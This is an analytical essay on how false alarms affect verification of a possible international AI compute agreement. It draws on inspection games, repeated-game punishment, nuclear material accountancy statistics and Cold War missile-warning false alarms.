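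An AI model's stated confidence can be a poor estimate of p. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When asked to predict a person's age at death to within a year, they claimed a 34% chance of success, but the real chance was about 10%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 mostly newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, using a score that penalises confident mistakes. The best two did about as well as a human volunteer. Five did worse than they would have by guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence.

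Even a well-calibrated model, one that is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, can mislead if the base rate changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a model on test cases of which half are violations. A report of 99% then means the evidence is 99 times as likely if there is a violation as if there is none. Among the 1,000 data centres, where violations are far rarer, the same evidence implies a probability of violation of about 0.4%. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, adds that raising an alarm whenever a calibrated score exceeds a threshold does not control the false-alarm probability, because that also depends on the base rate.

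### Violations respond to the monitor

These calculations treat violations as happening at a fixed rate, like faults in a machine, but governments can change their behaviour when they know how the monitor works. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers inspections that sample one object in ten and detect 90% of the nuclear warheads they inspect. A violator with five warheads in orbit would face a 37% chance of discovery, which may be enough to deter it. The analysis assumes that inspections never produce false positives. If they did, deterrence would lower the base rate of violations, and a larger share of alarms would be false.

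Kaplow's 2013 article shows that the best threshold for a penalty does not depend on the base rate when the rule's purpose is to influence behaviour. Slightly lowering the threshold deters some violations but also discourages some permitted work, such as small training runs that the monitor might mistake for forbidden ones. The threshold should fall until the extra harm prevented no longer exceeds the value of the work lost. A stricter standard of proof can increase the number of wrongful penalties, because more operators may then take on permitted work that looks suspicious. Predicting whether that would happen requires knowing how the parties would respond to the threshold, which Bayes' rule cannot provide.

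## Game theory: punishing on imperfect evidence

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, so analysts can use it to work out how a government would respond to a monitor's error rates. The answers depend heavily on how much an alarm harms a party that did nothing wrong.

### One inspector and one inspected party

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that might gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding an inspection scheme that ideally makes the party comply, even though the party would plan any violation around the inspections.

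A version with false alarms appears in the work of Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. A violator gains d if the inspector misses the violation and loses b if the inspector detects it. A false alarm costs a compliant party f. If D is the detection probability and a is the false-alarm probability, a violator expects d(1 − D) − bD and a compliant party expects −fa. Complying is therefore the better choice when:

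bD − d(1 − D) > fa

Avenhaus assumes that f is smaller than b, as it would be if someone cleared up the false alarm. An automated enforcer imposes the same penalty after every alarm, which makes f equal to b. The condition then becomes:

b(D − a) > d(1 − D)

Deterrence depends on the gap between the detection and false-alarm probabilities. Suppose that an undetected violation is worth 10, the penalty is 30, and the monitor detects 30% of violations and has a 10% false-alarm probability. A violator's expected loss is 2. If a compliant party loses 5 clearing up a false alarm, its expected loss is only 0.5, so it complies. If every alarm brings the full penalty, a compliant party's expected loss is 3, and it would do better by cheating.

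False alarms also affect the inspector. If the party always complied, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop. But if the inspector stopped, the party would cheat. Avenhaus shows that the only stable outcome is for both to act partly at random. If a false alarm does the inspector a tenth as much harm as detecting a violation prevents, and the monitor has a 90% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm probability, the party cheats about 0.55% of the time. Doubling the false-alarm probability roughly doubles how often the party cheats.

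The outcome changes if the inspector can make a binding promise to inspect every time at an announced false-alarm probability. The inspector then picks the lowest probability that deters cheating, and the party complies. A lower probability would mean missing too many violations, so deterrence requires some false alarms. Software that always runs the test at a published threshold is one way to make the promise believable. Automating the test would be enough, and a person could still decide on the penalty.

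An inspector who cared only about detection would raise the false-alarm probability as far as possible. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) therefore assumes that the parties agree on a total false-alarm probability and that nuclear inspectors choose their statistical tests within that limit.

False alarms may matter little if someone reliably resolves them. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, modelled two surprise visits a year to a nuclear plant and concluded that inspectors could ignore false alarms when choosing the dates of the visits. They assumed that inspectors clarify each alarm, that this places little burden on the operator, and that inspections then continue as before. An automatic shutdown would burden the operator more than they assumed and might prevent inspections from continuing as before.

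### Why compliant parties sometimes have to suffer

Most agreements last for years, and the usual threat against a violator is to withdraw the agreement's benefits for a while. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this threat in a cartel, a group of firms that limit production to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much its rivals produce, so a low price might mean that someone is cheating or that customers are buying less. The firms agree that if the price falls below a trigger level, they will all compete normally for a fixed period before limiting production again.

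When the scheme works, no firm cheats, and every firm knows this. The firms can therefore infer that a low price is due to weak demand, but they still have to start the price war. If they did not respond to low prices, each firm could overproduce and blame weak demand, and restraint would no longer be in any firm's interest.

This argument for punishing parties that are probably innocent applies less broadly to treaties than to cartels. In the cartel, the price is the only evidence, but a treaty body can look for more. The threat of punishment is not weakened if the body clears a party because of a log file that a violator could not have produced, but it is weakened if the body lets a party off because everyone assumes it is honest. The only unavoidable wrongful punishments are those that remain after investigators have used all the available evidence.

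To see how much punishment this could mean, suppose an agreement tests each party once a quarter, and an alarm leads to T quarters of punishment, with no tests during that time. On average, a compliant party has 1/a normal quarters, including the one with the alarm, followed by T quarters of punishment. The share of time it spends in punishment is:

T / (1/a + T) = aT / (1 + aT)

With a 5% false-alarm probability and four quarters of punishment, 20 normal quarters are followed, on average, by four punished ones, so a party that never cheats spends one sixth of its time in punishment. Green and Porter derive an equivalent formula. In their example, a cartel with a 2.5% chance of a trigger each week and price wars of ten weeks would spend a fifth of its time in price wars. Their figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s.

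Shorter punishments are easier on compliant parties but deter less. Let a normal quarter under the agreement be worth 1 to a party and a punished quarter 0, and suppose the party cares as much about later quarters as about this one. A punishment then costs it T/(1 + aT). This is slightly less than T because false alarms would have spoiled some of those quarters anyway. Cheating for one quarter raises the chance of this loss from a to D, so it does not pay if the gain is less than:

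(D − a) × T / (1 + aT)

The table uses a 5% false-alarm probability and an 80% detection probability, and measures the gain in quarters of normal benefits.

| Quarters of punishment | Time a compliant party spends punished | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 29% | 4.3 |

Cutting the punishment from four quarters to two roughly halves the undeserved punishment of a compliant party, but it also cuts the largest gain deterred by almost half. Better evidence can reduce undeserved punishment without weakening deterrence. If the false-alarm probability fell to 1% and detection stayed at 80%, a punishment of about 3.3 quarters would deter the same gain as four quarters do in the table, and compliant parties would spend about 3% of their time in punishment.

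Green and Porter's firms cannot tell which of them cheated, so a price war hurts them all. A treaty that suspended all its benefits after any alarm would have the same problem. If ten compliant parties each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm every quarter, the chance of at least one alarm in a quarter would be 40%. If each alarm suspended the treaty for a year, it would be suspended 62% of the time. Penalties aimed at one party avoid this, provided the monitor can tell whose data centre caused the alarm.

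Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, found that the best schemes can have a "bang-bang" property, meaning that they use only the best and worst available outcomes. A harsh penalty can deter even if it follows only the most incriminating signals, which compliant parties seldom produce. A mild penalty has to follow weaker signals too, and these are less reliable for telling violators from compliant parties. This conflicts only partly with proposals for graduated consequences, such as Daley's, because a closer inspection is not a punishment. The theory also assumes that the error rates are known. If they turned out to be higher than expected, a scheme with only harsh penalties would do much more damage.

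Punishment also deters less if a government cares little about the future. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit on the strength of incentives that depends on how precise the monitoring is and how heavily the parties discount later payoffs. A government that expects AI to change the balance of power within a year may not care about losing benefits the year after, so deterring it would require more precise monitoring.

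### Feuds that start with one error

Two rival governments might have no shared body to decide when a punishment should end. The standard model of this situation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. The well-known strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

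Tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating defections. Only another error can end the feud, and it may instead leave both defecting. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the long-run average score as 2.25 per round, compared with 3 for unbroken cooperation. Making errors rarer does not raise this average, because each feud then lasts longer. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise reports that performance drops sharply even at arbitrarily low error rates.

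Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity to tit for tat, so that a player sometimes cooperates after the other defects. With the scores above, the formula in Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* sets the chance of forgiveness at one third. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points in the first round and risks losing 3 in the next. With a higher chance of forgiveness, the expected loss would be less than 2, and players could expect to gain from occasional cheating. At one third, a feud ends after two retaliations on average.

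Another remedy is contrition. Contrite tit for tat keeps track of who defected without provocation. A player who defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it, and both players then return to cooperation. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors. Once players have adapted, contrition restores cooperation even faster, without the risk of exploitation.

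Wu and Axelrod studied mistakes in carrying out a move, but a false alarm is a mistake in seeing one. The accused party did cooperate, so it has nothing to be contrite about and treats the penalty as an unprovoked attack. Boerlijst and colleagues show that after such a mistake, two contrite players fall into the same alternating feud as two tit-for-tat players. Contrition would help only if both governments accepted a common record of who was at fault, and if the accused accepted its penalty even when it knew the record was wrong. The accused would accept the penalty much more readily if it could expect compensation later.

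A strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round, can recover from a misperceived move. One player defects, then both do, and then both cooperate again. But Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov was not robust. Its recovery also includes a round in which both sides defect, which may do serious damage if defecting means disabling each other's data centres.

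The simulations support these remedies only under certain conditions. Boerlijst and colleagues let strategies compete and mutate, with a 0.1% chance of error in each move. When the temptation to defect was high, 79 of 100 runs that began with constant defection ended with contrite tit for tat or close variants of it. But all the errors were in carrying out moves, which is the kind of error contrition can fix.

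Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran a 63-program contest that tit for tat had originally won. Without errors, tit for tat still won 63% of 25,000 runs. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than average, so it did not win through generosity. Knight and colleagues accept that the test is somewhat unfair, because most of the programs were not written with errors in mind. Several of them did well in a larger field of 272 strategies, where the best of the original entries came fifth with 1% errors and third with 5%. The right amount of forgiveness seems to depend on the other strategies in the contest.

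The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied similar models to arms control, where each government sees its rival's weapons programme only through imperfect intelligence. A simple precaution is to retaliate only after two apparent violations in a row. If each round has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two in a row is 0.25%. But a lasting fault, such as the oscillating power controller, can trigger false alarms in consecutive rounds, and a rival that knew the rule could safely cheat every other round.

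### Two automated enforcers and a saboteur

Suppose the United States and China each have an automated enforcer that can slow the other's chips. The American system raises a false alarm and slows some Chinese chips. The Chinese system classifies this as a breach and slows some American chips, and the American system responds the same way. If each response began a minute after the previous one began and lasted a minute, each country would suffer about 720 slowdowns in a day. If each system instead kept up its penalty until the other stopped, both penalties would continue indefinitely.

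Governments can also fall into feuds, but they have time to ask what the other side is responding to, and the law of countermeasures limits how they may retaliate. Automated enforcers would need an equivalent rule. The simplest would be to label each penalty with the alarm that caused it and never treat a labelled penalty as a new violation. A government could abuse this rule by inventing alarms, so officials would have to check the labels afterwards. Limiting each system to one penalty until a person reviewed the case would stop the feud even if the labels failed.

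Even without a feud, false alarms suspend an agreement more often when there are two monitors than when there is one. If each monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, and an alarm from either one suspends the agreement for a year, the agreement would be suspended about 28% of the time, compared with about 17% with a single monitor.

A third party that wanted to harm both countries could plant false signals, for example by running the decoy programs described earlier. Suppose it succeeded in about 16% of quarters, whether or not the target was cheating. With the table's error rates and four quarters of punishment, the false-alarm probability would rise from 5% to 20%, and a compliant party would spend 44% of its time in punishment instead of 17%. The largest gain from cheating that punishment could deter would fall from 2.5 to 1.4, because complying would no longer protect a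 party much from punishment. Generosity helps less against sabotage than against random errors, since a saboteur can respond to forgiveness by planting more signals. A real violator could also plausibly claim that someone had planted the evidence.

### Limits of the models

Green and Porter acknowledge that their assumptions are restrictive. Their firms know one another's costs, all see the same price, and operate in an industry that stays the same over time. Few of these conditions would hold for an AI agreement. Governments do not know how much a forbidden training run would be worth to a rival, and the value may change with each new model. They would also have private intelligence, so one might see a violation where another saw nothing. A change of leader can make a patient government impatient.

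The most serious problem is that deterrence in a repeated game depends on having later rounds in which to punish. With the table's error rates, even a permanent suspension would deter a party from cheating only if it expected to gain less than 15 quarters' worth of the agreement's benefits, because false alarms would probably have ended the agreement within a few years. A government might expect to gain more than that from a secret training run if it believed the resulting model would give it a lasting lead over every rival. The threat of later punishment would not deter that government, so the other parties would have to detect the run and stop it before it finished.

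## Nuclear material accountancy: setting a false-alarm probability

Nuclear inspectors have to choose a false-alarm probability for real plants, whereas game theory takes it as given. Statisticians at the IAEA have described in published work how inspectors choose it and what can go wrong. The inspectors use nuclear material accountancy, which compares the amount of uranium or plutonium a plant should hold, according to its records, with the amount measured there.

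### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, the plant's operator takes stock. The shortfall against the records is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 120 kg left. If the operator finds 118.5 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.5 kg. If the operator finds 121 kg, the MUF is −1 kg, an apparent gain.

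Whether 1.5 kg matters depends on the form of the material. If a plant handles separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a MUF of zero, and any other value points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. If a plant handles powders and liquids, a MUF of exactly zero would be surprising, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and material sticks to the equipment.

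The standard deviation (σ) of the material unaccounted for (MUF) describes how large the measurement errors usually are. The IAEA's expected values for σ date from the 1970s and are percentages of the material involved: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent fuel) and 25% for separately stored waste.

The IAEA judges whether a loss is serious by comparing it with the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. Cochran (2005) considers this much too high in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* and repeats an earlier proposal to divide it by about eight.

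In 1977, an advisory group gave the agency numerical goals for the quantity to detect, the time allowed for detection, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The agency accepted them as guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The time allowed depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. Unless the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it aims to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran objects that a state could make weapon parts from plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still detect the diversion too late.

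### Deriving the alarm threshold

Burr, Bonner and colleagues write in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that the MUF roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero when nothing is missing, because a material balance combines many measurements. About 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations (σ) above its centre, so an alarm threshold of 1.645σ has a 5% false-alarm probability.

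If someone removes an amount L, the whole curve moves up by L. For 95% of the shifted curve to lie above the threshold, its centre must be another 1.645σ beyond it. The smallest loss that the test detects with 95% probability is therefore:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Detecting a loss of 8 kg requires a σ of no more than 8/3.29, or about 2.4 kg. A plant with a 1% error could achieve this only if it handled less than about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

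Large plants handle far more plutonium. One that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, handles 8,000 kg. A 1% error gives a σ of 80 kg, and the smallest loss the test reliably detects is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Losing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. The operator could lower the threshold until the test caught 95% of 8 kg losses, but the test would then raise an alarm in 94% of years when nothing was missing.

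Even a much smaller plant can miss the goal. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a plant that handles 800 kg a year with an error of 0.5%. Its σ is 4 kg, so a yearly test would detect an 8 kg loss about 64% of the time. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, but Bonner and colleagues note that the detection probability of these measures is hard to quantify.

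The next table shows what a lower false-alarm probability costs. All the losses are those that the test would detect with 95% probability.

| False-alarm probability | Alarm threshold | Smallest loss detected | In the 8,000 kg plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645σ | 3.29σ | 263 kg |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 3.97σ | 318 kg |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 4.74σ | 379 kg |

Lowering the false-alarm probability from 5% to 0.1% makes false alarms 50 times rarer but raises the smallest detectable loss by only 44%. A strict threshold therefore seems worthwhile, as long as σ is correct and the errors follow a normal distribution.

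### Comparing two sets of measurements

The material unaccounted for (MUF) is calculated from the operator's own measurements, so an operator who diverted plutonium could falsify them to hide the loss. Inspectors therefore remeasure a random sample of containers, often with portable radiation detectors, which are usually less accurate than the operator's laboratory analysis.

Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, describe two tests of these paired measurements. The first raises an alarm if the two figures for any one container differ by more than three standard deviations, which happens by chance about 0.3% of the time for each container if the test counts differences in both directions. The second is designed to detect a pattern of small differences. It multiplies the average difference in the sample by the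 total number of containers to estimate how much the operator has overstated the stock. Subtracting this estimate, called D, from the operator's MUF gives the inspectors' version of the MUF.

Suppose a store has 200 drums, and inspectors remeasure 20 and find an average of 0.05 kg less than the operator declared. D is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. But suppose also that each comparison has a random error of 0.1 kg, and that all of them share a calibration error of 0.02 kg. The standard deviation of D is then:

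200 × √(0.1²/20 + 0.02²) = 6 kg

The apparent 10 kg shortfall does not trigger an alarm because it is below the threshold of three standard deviations, or 18 kg. Remeasuring all 200 drums would reduce the standard deviation only from 6 kg to 4.2 kg, because the calibration error would remain.

### Twelve tests a year

A single yearly balance cannot meet a one-month detection goal, so large plants also balance their accounts every 10 to 30 days. More frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm during the year. If a compliant plant faces twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, its chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-alarm probability of about 0.43% per test, which means raising the threshold from 1.645σ to about 2.63σ.

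Real monthly balances are not independent. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so if the operator overestimates it, the first MUF will be too low and the second too high. This gives neighbouring months' MUFs a correlation of −0.48 in one of Bonner and colleagues' examples. The correlation hardly changes the 46%, because it only makes two alarms in a row less likely.

A calibration error that lasts all year has a larger effect, because it pushes every month's MUF in the same direction. In another of their examples, the correlations between months are 0.58 to 0.67. If every pair of months had a correlation of 0.67, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would fall to about 21%. But the average number of false alarms would still be 0.6 a year, so they would cluster, averaging about three in each year that had any.

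Statisticians can remove the correlation by predicting each month's MUF from the earlier ones and testing only the difference between the actual and predicted values. They often combine this with Page's test, which keeps a running total. Each month, the software adds the new difference (in standard deviations), subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. With an allowance of 0.5, differences of 0.8, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.4 give totals of 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.5. Random errors tend to cancel out, while a steady loss builds up. Bonner and colleagues set the alarm threshold by simulation so that a compliant plant had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole year.

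They then simulated a plant that lost 0.3σ every month. When the correlations came mainly from shared stocktakes, testing each MUF separately detected the loss in 7% of simulated years, and Page's test on the adjusted figures detected it in 71%. When lasting calibration errors dominated, Page's test detected the loss in only 7% of years. Even a test designed with full knowledge of the loss pattern detected it in only 11%, so the plant would have needed better instruments to detect the loss reliably.

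Balancing the accounts more often doesn't help detect slow losses either. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a software guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, explains that for a fixed false-alarm probability, the best test for an unknown gradual loss uses only the total over the whole period. Errors in the intermediate stocktakes cancel out of that total. Monthly balances are better for detecting a sudden theft and help show when it happened.

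### When the assumed errors are wrong

All these false-alarm probabilities are nominal, meaning that they hold only if the assumed errors are right. Inspectors have to estimate σ from past measurements, which may be few. *Setting Alarm Thresholds in Measurements with Systematic and Random Errors* (2019) considers a case with three past inspections, ten paired measurements in each, and random and systematic errors of equal size. If the inspectors set the threshold at 1.65 times their estimate of σ, there is only a 38% chance that the real false-alarm probability is 5% or less.

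To be 99% sure of keeping the false-alarm probability within 5%, inspectors would have to use 2.94 times the estimate, or 4.23 times if the systematic error were four times the random error. The main limitation is the number of inspections. Readings from the same inspection share a calibration, so thirty readings from three inspections provide only three observations of the systematic error. Inspectors could avoid assuming a particular error distribution, but Burr and colleagues calculate in their overview that this would take data from 130 inspection periods, which they call impractical.

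Underestimating σ does proportionately more damage when the threshold is strict. The following table assumes that the real σ is 1.5 times the estimate.

| Intended false-alarm probability | Real false-alarm probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 6% | 6 times |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 times |

The strict threshold still produces the fewest false alarms, but its actual false-alarm rate exceeds the intended rate by the largest factor. A treaty that relied on a rate of one in a thousand to justify automatic penalties would punish compliant parties 20 times as often as its designers expected.

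Errors of this size are realistic. For one method of measuring uranium enrichment, calculations from physical principles put the random error at up to about 1%, but Burr and colleagues report 2% to 4% in field comparisons for drums of uranium oxide. If inspectors assumed a total error of 1% and the true error was 2%, a three-standard-deviation test would flag about 13% of honestly declared drums instead of 0.3%. The IAEA reduces this risk by estimating errors from past comparisons between operators' and inspectors' measurements, but this depends on having enough comparisons.

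Wrong error estimates affect some tests more than others. When Bonner and colleagues simulated large uncertainty in the error estimates, the probability of detecting a four-month loss ranged from 11% to 92% for a test on the cumulative MUF. For Page's test on the adjusted figures, the probability never fell below 96%. Most other published results also come from simulations. The IAEA keeps inspection data from individual plants confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many alarms at real plants were false.

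### From an alarm to a second measurement

An accountancy alarm leads to an inquiry, not a penalty, and staff can begin by looking for clerical mistakes. The IAEA (1982) statistical manual distinguishes a measurement error, where the reading differs from the true value, from a mistake, where the reported figure differs from the reading. The statistical tests assume there are no mistakes, so a misplaced decimal point can raise an alarm even if inspectors chose the threshold carefully.

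If the records are in order, staff can remeasure the containers, recalibrate the instruments and search the equipment for trapped material. Operators must record what they did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss, and each correction to the accounts must identify the entry it changes. If a serious question remains, the agency can refer the case to its Board, but by then it has much more evidence than the original number.

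An automated plant at Tokai, Japan, began making plutonium fuel in 1988, and powder gradually collected inside its machines and sealed glove boxes. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up, nearly nine significant quantities. The operator could estimate the amount with radiation detectors but could not weigh it. If those estimates had a 10% error, the standard deviation (σ) for the trapped plutonium alone would have been 7 kg, almost three times what the detection goal allows.

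The operator and the IAEA maintained that the plutonium was trapped in the equipment, not missing. The operator then cleaned and replaced equipment, at a reported cost of about $100 million, and by late 1996 had reduced the trapped amount to less than 10 kg. This supported their explanation, although it could not rule out a loss smaller than the measurement error. An automatic penalty in 1994 would have come two years before the best evidence was available.

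At the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, staff missed a real loss. In April 2005, a camera inspection found about 83 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel on the floor of a sealed cell. It contained about 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, which is 20 significant quantities of plutonium. The liquid had come from a broken pipe that had probably been leaking for months. A gap in the material accounts eventually prompted the inspection, but samples from the cell floor had contained uranium months earlier, and staff had not followed them up.

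The steel-lined cell held all the liquid, and nobody was hurt. A court later fined the operator £500,000 for safety failures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive partly blamed a culture in which staff tolerated alarms instead of questioning them. Frequent false alarms can therefore lead people to miss real problems, which is another reason to keep them rare.

THORP's accounts correctly showed that material was missing from the process, but nobody had stolen or diverted it. An automated enforcer that treated every large MUF (material unaccounted for) as a diversion would have made a false accusation.

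### Counting chips and computation

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, notes that counting is the only kind of measurement that can be completely accurate. A chip inventory is therefore like a store of fuel assemblies, where the expected difference between the recorded and counted stock is zero and every gap has a cause that someone can look for. A percentage tolerance would be a poor choice, because allowing a 1% difference in a stock of 100,000 chips would let 1,000 disappear without an inquiry.

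Computation is more like powder, because the amount has to be estimated. An inspector could estimate how much computing a data centre's chips did in a month, then subtract the declared jobs. For the earlier example of 10,000 H100 chips at half their rated speed, a 1% error in the estimate gives a σ of about 1.3 × 10²³ operations a month. A test with a 5% false-alarm probability would then reliably detect a hidden run of about 4.3 × 10²³ operations.

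That detection limit would be low enough to catch training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would prohibit. But it is more than 40 times the 10²² operations at which the draft would require approval, and detecting a run that small would require an error of about 0.02%. With 100,000 chips and the same 1% error, the test would catch a run of 10²⁴ operations only about 19% of the time.

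An alarm about computation is also harder to investigate. Inspectors can reweigh a drum of plutonium, but a computation leaves only records and results. Inspectors could rerun a declared job if the operator had kept its inputs, so an agreement would have to specify in advance what operators must save. Without those records, a compliant operator might have no way to clear itself.

A new monitoring body would also lack the IAEA's long record of paired measurements, and it could not assume its errors followed a bell curve. That assumption works for material balances because they combine many separate measurements, but a score from one power trace may depend on a single cause, such as the oscillating power controller, that affects every reading in the same way.

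The body could learn about its errors by staging tests. For *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, researchers recorded a detector's readings as they removed plates from reactor fuel elements, and used the results instead of the usual bell curve. They were studying missed violations. To study false alarms, the body would need to run many kinds of permitted jobs in real data centres.

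Repeated testing would be a much bigger problem in a data centre than it is in a nuclear plant. A monitor that ran a test every five minutes would run about 105,000 a year. If the tests were independent, keeping the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5% would require a false-alarm probability of about one in two million per test. Checking that probability directly would take millions of traces from data centres known to be compliant.

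A running total like Page's, with one false-alarm limit for the whole year, would be easier to check. If an agreement covered 1,000 data centres and nearly all of them complied, a 5% limit would mean about 50 false alarms in the first year. If investigators found 150, they would know that the assumed errors were wrong.

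## Missile-warning records: false alarms from 1979 to 1995

Officers watching for missiles have only minutes to assess an alarm, while nuclear accountants can spend months explaining one. An intercontinental missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could have taken less. Both countries relied on computers to process the warnings. The false alarms from these systems are therefore the nearest thing to a test of how people respond when a machine wrongly reports an attack.

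### Three levels of conference

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the American warning system after a series of false alarms and reported their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The system used satellites to detect the infrared light of a burning missile engine, then ground radars to detect the missile itself a few minutes later. The radars provided independent confirmation, because a hot spot on the ground might trigger a satellite alert but would not show up on radar as a missile.

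At its command post in Colorado, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, received data from all the sensors. It sent its analysis to three other command posts: one at the Pentagon, a backup in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. These three also received some satellite and radar data directly, so their duty officers could compare two displays.

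When a reading was ambiguous, officers at the four posts held a conference. There were three levels, each involving more senior people.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
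| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Each level screened out false alarms. In a missile display conference, the officers assessed whether a reading could be a missile heading for North America, and NORAD's commander ended the conference once that question was settled. A threat assessment conference examined the threat more closely and started protective steps, such as preparing aircraft to escape. Only 147 of the 3,850 display conferences concerned a possible threat, and there were four threat assessment conferences.

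These figures do not give a false-alarm probability, partly because some routine conferences resulted only from staff adjusting a sensor. But the military kept the satellites sensitive enough not to miss a launch, and in 1980 this resulted in about a dozen conferences a day.

The figures for display conferences also leave out most errors inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD kept no record of these errors before June 1980, but its spokesmen thought they happened two or three times a year. At that rate, about four would have occurred in the 18 months, yet such errors caused two of the four threat assessment conferences.

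Real objects caused the other two false alarms. In October 1979, a radar on the West Coast mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a White House military aide who was on the call, recalled in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in the defence secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

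In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. The computers calculated that one of them might land in any of several places, including Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

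In both cases, officers could resolve the alarm by tracking the object for longer. A computer error can display an attack of any size even when there is no object to track.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a massive Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that software simulating an attack was running as a test of the computers, and its output somehow reached the live displays. This corrects the popular story that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure.

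*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a report in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command had noticed that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches, though both were working normally. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes, but an Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes after the test data appeared.

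By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. The president was not on board. Brown reported that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown's report is more detailed and was written closer to the event.

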